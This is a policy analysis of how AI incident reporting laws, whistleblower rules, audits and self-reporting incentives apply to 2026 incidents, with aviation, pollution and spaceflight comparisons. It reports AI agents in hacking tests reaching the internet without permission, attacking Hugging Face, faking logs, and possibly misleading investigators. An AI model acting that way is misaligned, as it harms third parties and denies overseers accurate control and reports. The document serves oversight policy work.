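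In the Hugging Face case, a test of reasonable certainty would start the clock on 20 July, when OpenAI determined that its agents were probably responsible. A test of actual knowledge would start it the same day, or slightly later if "probably" isn't enough. A diligence test would start it earlier. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its internal services. A diligent company would arguably have checked its own tests at once. Anthropic needed only a day to find its incidents, which suggests that OpenAI could have had an answer by 17 or 18 July, although Anthropic knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for.

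The choice of test matters far more for Anthropic's own incidents. Under an actual-knowledge test, the company knew of them on 24 July, while under a diligence test it could be treated as having known in April.

Actual knowledge is the simplest standard to apply, but it gives a company a reason not to look for unexpected behaviour. It also leaves open whose knowledge counts. It could be that of the team that saw the agents' activity in May, the staff on call in June or the leaders who understood its significance only later. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, slow internal communication postpones the deadline.

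A standard of reasonable belief leaves developers less room to delay. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress, would use this standard, and the EU's code of practice similarly requires a report when a developer reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. Anthropic's response shows that companies can act on this basis. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, a day before it confirmed the incidents, because some transcripts suggested that a model might have reached the internet.

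Under the diligence test, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant. But whoever applies the test may be misled by hindsight, because six runs in 141,006 look easy to find once somebody has found them. The test could also discourage reviews like Anthropic's. If the April incident had been reportable under SB 53, and the deadline had run from when a diligent company would have noticed it, Anthropic would already have been months late when it found the incident. For that reason, a cautious lawyer might have advised against opening the old transcripts.

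It would probably work better to start the reporting clock when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and to have a separate penalty for failing to look for incidents. SB 53 has a weak version of that separate penalty. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that failing to follow it can bring a penalty. So a developer that promised to monitor its tests and didn't could be fined even if it never discovered an incident. But the framework only has to cover identifying the narrow class of events that the law makes reportable.

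### Victims, researchers and government testers

An overseer can also learn of an event from someone other than the developer. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. But few victims seem to notice such events themselves. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed its models' activity, and Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email.

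Victims who do notice an incident may not recognise what kind it is. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies. If there has been no death, injury or catastrophe, it qualifies only if a model deceived its developer, which a victim cannot observe. Hugging Face could have told the state that an AI agent had attacked it, but not that the agent had faked its logs inside another company.

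Outside researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki because a wiki keeps a public record of its edits. Agents that stay inside private systems leave no public record.

Government testing is a more systematic source. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unauthorised actions in its test runs. An institute that tests models from several companies can also notice patterns that no single developer would see. Wijk and colleagues mention, for instance, that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. But an institute can test only the models it receives, and only a few OpenAI staff used the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

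### Employees

Staff at a developer may know about an event weeks before anyone outside. According to Mayer Brown's summary of SB 53, a frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from disclosing certain information, or retaliate against one who does. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

Employees may disclose that the developer is breaking the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists the permitted recipients as the state Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. The disclosures are exempt from public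 records requests. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to order the company to stop. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig explains that the company must give an employee who made a disclosure monthly updates on its investigation, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of disclosures. This could help when the responsible leaders do not grasp what some of their staff have seen, as at OpenAI in early July. A quarterly summary would have been too slow to prevent the attack, but it would make it harder for directors to claim later that they had not been told.

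Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the rules apply only to employees whose contracts are under California law. They would probably not protect a developer's engineer in London. They apparently would not cover staff at an outside testing firm such as Irregular either, since those staff do not work for the developer.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to tell the Attorney General in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. She would also have needed reasonable cause to think that this posed a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. That would have been hard to argue before the attack, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires harm on a large scale. California officials doubted that even the attack was reportable.

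The engineer would have had a stronger position if the company had broken its own published framework. Doing so violates SB 53, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a legal violation, whatever their job. So if a framework specifically promises to monitor tests, an employee can safely report the company for breaking that promise.

The whistleblower rules cover more models than the reporting duty does. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a critical safety incident in terms of foundation models, the wider class of general-purpose models, and does not require the model to exceed the computing threshold. An employee who handles the risks of a frontier developer's smaller models can therefore qualify for protection. But the permitted recipients of an employee's report do not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives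 the company's own incident reports. An employee who used that office's public portal would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Auditors could look for unreported events without waiting for an employee to risk reporting them. California's SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits of developers, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final version of SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved before each release.

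Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which legally requires developers to undergo audits. The law is so new that the first audits have probably not begun. Because audits are periodic, an auditor may arrive months after an event. The auditor can still check whether the company logged the event and followed its own procedures, but the overseer will hear of it late.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and could see problems as they arise. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised to match this at OpenAI. Neither pledge is legally binding, and it is unclear whether evaluators have started work under either. An evaluator working at OpenAI on 27 June might have questioned the advice to let the test continue, but the government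 would have learned what happened only if the evaluator had been free to report it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, calls for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for a company that ignores it. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". There is no clear sign that any auditor has begun work.

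### The METR and Redwood inquiry

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can learn when a company voluntarily gives them access, and the limits of that arrangement. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. OpenAI did not pay them but provided free computing credits.

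On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. Wijk and colleagues say this substantially deepened their understanding, and they praise OpenAI's staff for answering questions openly.

OpenAI set the period for the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the agents' activity in May, when an OpenAI team first saw them break the rules, and 14 to 20 July, when the company investigated an alert and connected its agents with the attack.

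The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of their actions, their reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. They agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how effectively OpenAI had investigated the problem and planned to fix it.

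The investigators therefore had no mandate to assess the staff's decisions, even those made within the agreed period. The alert of 27 June and the takeover of the internal service both happened in that period, but none of the seven questions was about why OpenAI let testing resume. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that there was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

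A reporting deadline that starts at discovery depends on when the company knew of the event. The date of 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. Hugging Face can confirm when OpenAI contacted it, but not what OpenAI's staff suspected beforehand. Nothing in the inquiry contradicts OpenAI's account, but that account isn't independent evidence of when the company knew.

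OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators say that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also write that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

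METR had proposed a wider inquiry before the OpenAI inquiry began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the wider inquiry would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this might take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry did a good job of establishing the basic facts about the agents' conduct.

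A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should compel companies to accept investigations of incidents above a set level of severity, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for American air accidents. The European Commission can already demand documents from developers, but an agency would also need people and tools to interpret them. The METR and Redwood team used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. It had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

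## Why a company reports or stays silent, and what would change it

A developer that has found an incident and traced it to its own model must still decide whether to report it. For most of the incidents of 2026, it was unclear whether the law required a report, so the decision depended partly on how much reporting would burden the company and how likely outsiders were to find out. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million, a company that cared only about money would often stay silent. Making reports confidential and less burdensome would probably change more decisions than a slightly larger fine, and so would making incidents easier to trace.

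### The cost of a report and the risk of silence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modelled when someone who has done harm will report it. In their model, a person who reports pays a fixed sanction, r. A person who stays silent is investigated with probability p and, if investigated, pays a sanction s. Someone who cares only about the average cost reports when r is no greater than p × s. If the chance of an investigation is 30% and s is $10 million, silence costs $3 million on average, so the person would report if r were $3 million or less.

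An authority can save money by setting r equal to p × s. Breaking the rule then costs as much on average as before, so people have no extra reason to break it, and the authority no longer has to investigate those who confess.

An AI developer often has more to fear from publicity than from a fine, so the theory needs adapting. Let L be what the company loses in customers, contracts and lawsuits when the public learns of an event. If the company announces the event, it loses L for certain. If it stays silent, it loses L only if outsiders discover the event, which has probability p. But then it also loses s, which now stands for the penalty for not reporting plus the trust the company forfeits by having hidden something. Public reporting pays when

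L ≤ p(L + s).

A confidential report to an overseer costs k, mostly in staff time, legal advice and the trouble of answering questions. Outsiders may still discover the event on their own, and the company then loses L whether or not it has filed the report. L therefore drops out of the comparison, and confidential reporting pays when

k ≤ p × s.

In a hypothetical case, publicity would cost a company $50 million, a confidential report would cost $5 million, and outsiders would have a 30% chance of discovering a problem the company kept quiet. If they did discover it, the company's silence would have to cost it about $117 million on top of the publicity to make public reporting worthwhile, but only about $17 million to make confidential reporting worthwhile. The table shows how these amounts change with the chance of discovery.

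| Chance that outsiders find out | Extra cost of exposed silence (s) needed for public reporting | Extra cost (s) needed for confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million | $50 million |
| 30% | $117 million | $17 million |
| 60% | $33 million | $8 million |
| 90% | $6 million | $6 million |

Raising the chance of discovery from 30% to 60% halves the amount needed for a confidential report and cuts the amount needed for a public report by more than two-thirds. The amount for a public report falls further because the company now expects to lose most of the $50 million anyway, so it gains less by keeping quiet.

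California's $1 million cap is far below all of these amounts. In the example, a confidential report costs five times as much as the fine, so the fine alone would not justify reporting even if discovery were certain. Almost all of the deterrent would have to come from lost trust. At the European maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover, a large developer's fine could be several times $117 million. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act's penalty of $2 million a day would pass $17 million after nine days and $117 million after 59. If an event does not trigger the law's reporting requirement, as most of the 2026 incidents arguably did not in California, none of these penalties applies and the company risks only its reputation.

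Kaplow and Shavell offer several reasons why people stay silent. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small, or people may underestimate the chance of discovery or the size of the penalty. Some don't know that they have done anything reportable, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is on a list of regulated toxins. Others know that their own violation is unlikely to be discovered. A developer whose agent has briefly entered a private system could be in that position, since few victims in 2026 noticed when this happened.

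### What the calculation leaves out

Anthropic's disclosure in July 2026 does not fit the bare calculation well. The victims it contacted had noticed nothing, so the chance of discovery looked low, yet the company told them and the public within a week. Conscience may explain this, since staff who believe a victim deserves to know don't need the threat of a fine. The company may also have expected candour to earn it trust, which would make L smaller than it first appears. And people were looking for similar cases after OpenAI's announcement, so the chance of discovery had probably risen.

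Developers also deal with the same officials and customers year after year. Once outsiders expose one concealed incident, they search for others, so each incident a company hides raises the risk that its others will be found. A record of candour may win a company the benefit of the doubt in an unclear case. But if its rivals report nothing, a company that reports everything may look like the dangerous one.

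The company pays the fine, but individuals decide whether to report. An executive who expects to lose her job over bad publicity may keep quiet even when shareholders would gain from a report. If she were personally liable for hiding an incident, it would be in her own interest to tell the overseer, whether or not the company would benefit.

Neither inequality includes harm to anyone other than the company. That omission is the main reason not to leave the decision to the company, even one that judges its own interests correctly. For instance, the month that Services Australia lost while OpenAI stayed silent costs OpenAI nothing unless someone can make it pay. Kaplow and Shavell make a related point about toxic spills, where an early report can limit the damage.

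### Why a duty to report can discourage looking

The cases so far involve a company that already knows what happened. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, studied the earlier decision whether to find out. In their theory, firms can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Silence makes buyers only somewhat wary, because the firm may not have tested its product.

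If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that tests must publish bad results too. Its gain from testing is then its average profit when buyers know the true risk, minus its profit when they assume an average risk. Under a voluntary rule, the firm can stay silent about a bad result, which makes testing more valuable to it. A duty to disclose therefore makes the firms that test reveal more, but it also reduces the number of firms that test.

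The same thing can happen with a developer's old logs. Suppose a company thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they contain a reportable incident, and a report would cost $5 million. A duty to report then adds $1 million to the expected cost of searching. If the law punishes only what a company knew and hid, the company can avoid that cost without risking a penalty by leaving the logs unread. But it also loses the chance to fix a dangerous flaw before it causes worse trouble.

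Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the circumstances. Voluntary disclosure can be better because it leads to more testing, which brings buyers more good news. This advantage means little for incident reports, which convey bad news, often about harm to people who never bought the product. The theory therefore gives only weak support to voluntary reporting of AI incidents, though a duty to report would still discourage developers from looking for problems. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that sellers, whose position is much like a developer's, should have to disclose what they know.

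Governments could require companies to test their products, but regulators know too little to do this well. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not to test them for a heavier rider or to test the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could perfectly control how much firms test.

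A minimum testing duty for AI would have similar gaps. A rule that required developers to review the logs of their hacking tests would have uncovered Anthropic's break-ins months earlier, but it would have missed the visa applications, which a model filed during an unrelated test. A partial duty is still better than a reporting law that rewards companies for not looking for problems, and regulators can extend the duty as new kinds of incident appear.

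Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise some of their reports, so that nobody is worse off for having looked for problems. They cite evaluators such as METR, who think that reporting at regular intervals removes the temptation to rush an assessment just before a release.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous approach procedure and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

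The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn.

A safe harbour is a rule that reduces or removes penalties for those who report promptly and truthfully. The FAA uses one to encourage pilots to report. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation in some other way. It can still record the violation. The protection does not cover deliberate acts, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot cannot use it if the FAA has found her in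 violation within the past five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports under this system. That total does not show what share of mistakes pilots report, since nobody can count the unreported ones. A pilot who has made an honest mistake loses almost nothing by reporting it (k is close to zero), and may even gain (k is negative), because filing gives the pilot protection.

Reporting rates are better measured for collisions with birds and other wildlife. Wei and Heim cite Dolbeer's estimate that 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Hitting a bird carries little blame, so more embarrassing events are probably reported less often.

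A pilot mostly fears the regulator, which can promise not to punish her. An AI developer also fears how its customers and investors will react, and lawsuits from anyone it has harmed. The overseer cannot make promises on behalf of these groups and can only keep the report confidential.

### Companies that report their own pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a safe harbour under its audit policy since 1995. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the entire part of the fine that reflects the violation's seriousness. The reduction is 75% if the company found the violation some other way, so the policy gives companies a reason to look for violations as well as report them. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat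 violations and those that cause serious actual harm.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, or if they had legal immunity for what they disclosed. This fits the calculation, in which a higher chance of discovery and a smaller penalty for reporting both favour disclosure. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), by the same researchers, found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. Regulators also inspected these facilities less, and the improvement suggests that this was justified.

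*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations companies disclosed with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and they more often concerned paperwork and less often emissions. A company with a serious violation has more to lose from publicity and lawsuits, and a discount on the fine doesn't reduce those losses. If an agency overseeing AI offered only a discount, it might receive many reports about small deviations and few about break-ins.

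### What companies tell investors about AI incidents

Data on how often companies report AI incidents to an overseer barely exist, because the duties to report are so new. The closest substitute is what listed companies tell their investors. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database and could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for the twelve months after each incident.

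Companies identified only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in their filings. For another three, they mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence but did not clearly describe the incident. For 278, they used only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and for 22 they said nothing relevant. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures.

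Most incidents that reached investors had visibly affected the accounts or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, the property website, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million at Cruise, its driverless-car company. Severity seemed to matter less. Filings gave substantive information on two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but seven cases in all are too few to show whether severity makes a difference.

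These figures show that a reporting duty based on financial importance captures very few AI incidents. They do not show that companies broke the law or hid anything. Securities law requires disclosure only of what would matter to a reasonable investor, and every incident was already public because the database draws on press reports. The sample also leaves out private companies, in practice OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of it. We can learn little from the study about what companies would tell an overseer under a duty written for that purpose.

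A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), checked only whether a company's filings had ever mentioned the type of risk behind an incident, not the incident itself. An AI model labelled most of the material, and its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk either before the event or in its next filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

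Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. System failures tend to cost the company money, whereas no single victim can easily sue over damage to public debate, so L is close to zero for such harms in the calculation. The company risks little by disclosing them, but it also has little reason to think about them.

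More warnings about AI in filings would not fix this. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk in their annual reports rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but that many of the passages were generic. Similarly, Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the warnings became less informative about later breaches. They also cite a more encouraging case from mining, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in their financial filings. The operators had to disclose what had happened, which is harder to cover with standard wording.

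### Seven proposals from GovAI

In September 2026 the research centre GovAI published seven recommendations for lawmakers in American states and the EU. Its paper, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, argues that existing reporting laws have important gaps, since the public learned of the summer's incidents in other ways. Some of the proposals would make incidents more likely to be discovered, while others would change which events companies must report or the downsides of reporting them.

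The brief would extend mandatory reporting to near misses, and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. This would remove the legal doubts that surrounded the Hugging Face breach. But outsiders are least likely to discover these events. If the chance of discovery is 5% and a confidential report costs $5 million, reporting saves the company money only if it expects discovery to cost more than $100 million. If the report costs $500,000, that threshold falls to $10 million. A duty to report near misses therefore needs either a very short reporting form or an overseer that can find out about them independently.

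Better ways to trace an agent to the company responsible would raise the chance of discovery, which the table shows has a large effect on public reporting. If Hugging Face had been able to tell immediately whose agent had attacked it, OpenAI would have had almost nothing to gain from silence. Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, which could have a similar effect if researchers no longer have to fear being sued by the developer whose model they examine.

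GovAI also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. A company that deletes its logs after a month can be fairly sure that nobody will ever prove what happened. If it must keep them for years, an auditor or investigator may find an incident long after the company decided not to report it. Preserved logs also give the company less reason to avoid looking for incidents, because someone else may find them later. But logs don't help if nobody reads them, as Anthropic's transcripts from April showed.

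Independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses could discourage reporting if it applied only to companies that report. A company that expects investigators to spend weeks in its offices will count that as a cost of reporting. If the cost rises from $5 million to $15 million, the loss needed to make a confidential report worthwhile rises from $17 million to $50 million. The overseer could reduce this problem by investigating serious incidents however it learns of them, and by treating companies that stayed silent more harshly. According to the brief, EU law does not require an outside investigation even when a developer has reported an incident.

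The recommended pilot of safe harbours would lower the cost of reporting only by the penalty removed, which in California is at most $1 million. The company in the earlier example would save more from a guarantee of confidentiality, because it would avoid the $50 million cost of publicity that would otherwise be certain. Safe harbours would matter more in the EU, where fines can be large enough to deter a company from making a doubtful report. They could also matter more in American states if maximum penalties rose.

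The last proposal is for developers to plan how to fix each failure, for the overseer to check that the fixes are made, and for the lessons to be shared across the industry. This gives an individual company little reason to report, since the work adds to its costs and it can learn from its rivals' reports without filing any itself. But this follow-up is how reports lead to fewer accidents. The United crew's near miss in 1974 was reported within one airline and led to no changes elsewhere.

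### Separate systems for learning and punishment

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and found that few try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible. The two aims call for different designs, because a voluntary system meant for learning will fail if reports go to an agency that can fine the people who file them. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need separate systems, such as a voluntary one like the FAA's and a channel through which citizens can prompt an audit.

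In the EU, by contrast, a developer's serious incident report goes to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the body that can fine the developer. The Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps, but it gives developers much less protection than pilots get when they report to NASA.

Several other designs combine channels. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. For AI, similar channels could serve the developer, the firm that runs its tests, the business that deploys the model and the owner of a website that an agent has entered. In most of the 2026 cases, these parties knew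 different parts of what happened.

Much of this design work assumed that harm would appear after release. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would make reporting mandatory for national security threats from AI, but only after deployment. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for reporting systems because many risks may become apparent only once a model is in use. That reasoning also applies to the 2026 incidents that happened before release, because the developers' tests had not predicted them.

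### Objections and replies

A broad duty to report could overwhelm the overseer with trivial reports. Kaplow and Shavell accept that self-reporting is sometimes not worth its administrative cost, such as for illegal left turns. In one version of their theory, self-reporting saves the authority money only if the cost of an investigation, multiplied by the chance of one, exceeds the cost of handling a confession, multiplied by the chance of no investigation. If the chance of investigation is 30%, an investigation must cost more than about 2.3 times as much as handling a confession. AI incidents probably meet this test easily, given that METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days on a single inquiry. Even if reporting saves money, an agency can still miss the one important report among hundreds. Combining minor events into a periodic summary, as Arnold and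 Llerena suggest, would reduce that risk.

A company that reports on suspicion will sometimes raise a false alarm, and the overseer may waste time or issue a needless warning. But waiting for certainty delays the report, and in the Medicare case certainty took OpenAI weeks. A mistaken confidential notice does little damage if the company can withdraw it. Making the same notice public could harm the company and frighten people for no reason, so public warnings should require firmer evidence.

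An overseer without enough skilled staff is a more serious problem, because it weakens every incentive in the calculation. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, the chance of punishment falls when investigators sometimes miss a violation that is in front of them. If an AI overseer would recognise a concealed incident in only half of the investigations that should reveal it, the loss from being caught would have to rise from $17 million to $33 million to make a confidential report costing $5 million worthwhile. More staff and better tools would therefore bring in more reports and help the agency understand them.

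Leaks can do as much damage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a confidential report becomes public when the event would otherwise have stayed secret. This adds $3.5 million to the cost of reporting in the example and raises the loss needed to make a report worthwhile to $28 million. Sharing reports between agencies makes a leak more likely with each additional office that receives them. Arnold and Llerena still favour sharing, provided there are clear rules on confidentiality, because information protects nobody if it stays in an office with no power to act on it. Removing details that identify the company before passing a report on would preserve much of the report's value to other developers.

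The remaining objection to safe harbours is that a company might spend less on preventing incidents if it could escape punishment by reporting them. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this by reducing the sanction for those who report, not removing it. The discount should equal the chance that the incident would otherwise have stayed hidden, so it is 70% when the chance of discovery is 30%, and 10% when the chance is 90%. A developer that finds an incident in its own old logs would get a large reduction, while one that reports the day after researchers have published their findings would get almost none. Excluding deliberate acts and repeat violations, as the FAA does, would limit abuse further. The safe harbour should also cover only penalties owed to the state, so that an organisation whose systems an agent has damaged can still claim compensation.

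## How spaceflight handles disclosure

A company that launches rockets under an American licence must tell the government within 24 hours if a flight does not go as planned, even if nobody is hurt. The AI laws of California and the EU mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. Spaceflight regulators can require a report without waiting for harm because the company files its plan before the launch, so both sides know what should have happened.

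### A regulator and a customer

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, also licenses commercial launches and re-entries to protect the public. NASA, often the customer, sets reporting duties through its contracts.

The FAA concentrates on protecting the "uninvolved public", people who have no part in a launch but could be hurt if it goes wrong, according to *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It does not certify rockets as safe, as it does airliners. A company's rocket can explode without the company breaking any rule, provided the wreckage falls inside the area it has cleared. FAA officials told GAO that the industry's approach is to "fail fast, fail safely, and fail forward". Since 2004, a moratorium that Congress has extended several times has generally barred the FAA from regulating the safety of crew and passengers.

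The same FAA office has a legal duty to promote the space industry as well as regulate it. That could make it reluctant to ground a company for long.

### From anomaly to mishap

The rules are in Title 14 of the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Its *Organization and Definitions* defines an anomaly as any condition during licensed activity that "deviates from what is standard, normal, or expected" in a system, process, facility or equipment. The definition lists no harms, so its drafters did not have to predict what might go wrong. A valve that opens late and a sensor reading that nobody can explain are both anomalies.

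Such a broad definition is workable because companies do not have to report most anomalies. They must report an anomaly quickly only if it amounts to a mishap, which the rules define by nine outcomes. Some of these involve harm, such as a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to property. Others can occur without harm, such as a malfunction of a safety-critical system, a failure of the company's safety procedures, the landing of hazardous debris outside the planned area, or an event that created a high risk of serious injury. The FAA's guidance for companies, *Part 450 Mishap Plan* (2021), explains that this last category is meant to cover near misses.

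The ninth outcome, failure to complete a launch or re-entry as planned, is the most useful comparison for AI. The company normally sends the FAA this plan at least 60 days before each mission, including the flight path, the places where rocket stages will fall and the intended landing sites, according to the eCFR. The company sets its own expectations, but it cannot rewrite them after the flight to make a failure look intentional.

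The company also lists its safety-critical systems when it applies for a licence, and the FAA treats the malfunction of any system on the list as a mishap. A company might prefer a short list, but the FAA reviews the list before granting the licence.

A 2026 test flight of SpaceX's Starship shows how the FAA separates the deviations that matter to it from the rest. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* reports that the booster could not light all its planned engines and hit the Gulf hard. The upper stage also had engine trouble, and SpaceX skipped a planned engine restart. The FAA required an investigation but did not identify the upper stage's engine trouble as a driving factor.

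### Deadlines and reports

The eCFR sets the deadlines for mishaps, and the eCFR's *Post-flight reporting* sets the one for other anomalies.

| Event | Deadline | What the company must send |
|---|---|---|
| Mishap with a death or serious injury | Immediately | Notice to the FAA's operations centre |
| Any other mishap | 24 hours | Notice to the FAA's operations centre |
| Any mishap | 5 days | Written preliminary report |
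| Other anomaly in countdown or flight that is material to the safety of the public and property | 90 days after the launch or re-entry | Post-flight report, including any corrective action |
| Any other anomaly | None | Nothing |

The operations centre is open day and night, whereas OpenAI's notice of the Medicare breach went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

The FAA's guidance also deals with the most common reasons for delay. A company that does not yet know the details should give notice anyway and say what it does not know. A company that is unsure whether an event qualifies should ask the FAA, whereas California's AI law leaves the developer to decide for itself. Telling an FAA inspector at the launch site does not count as notice, because the notice must go to the operations centre.

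The five-day report covers the sequence of events, the location of any hazardous debris, the damage and what anyone did to contain it. It must also describe possible consequences for similar vehicles, systems or operations. The FAA notes that different companies sometimes buy the same hardware or software, so this information could prevent the same failure elsewhere. The company must preserve data and physical evidence. For more serious mishaps, it must keep the records until any federal investigation ends and the FAA says the company may dispose of them.

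The guidance counts the 24 hours from the event, whereas most AI laws and bills count from discovery. Counting from the event is reasonable for rocket companies because a launch failure is hard to miss. Companies must also measure and record a vehicle's position and speed in real time throughout the flight.

### Virgin Galactic's missing notice

On 11 July 2021 Virgin Galactic flew its founder, Richard Branson, and five others to the edge of space from New Mexico. On the way down, their spacecraft spent one minute and 41 seconds outside the airspace that the FAA had cleared for it, but it landed safely. The public learned of the deviation on 1 September, when the *New Yorker* reported it. The next day the FAA said that the vehicle could not fly again until the agency had approved a final mishap report or decided that the problem did not affect public safety.

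The FAA announced on 29 September that the spacecraft had deviated from its assigned airspace and that Virgin Galactic had failed to report the deviation as required. The company arranged for a larger area of protected airspace on future flights and added steps to its procedures for notifying air traffic control in real time. The FAA then allowed it to resume flying.

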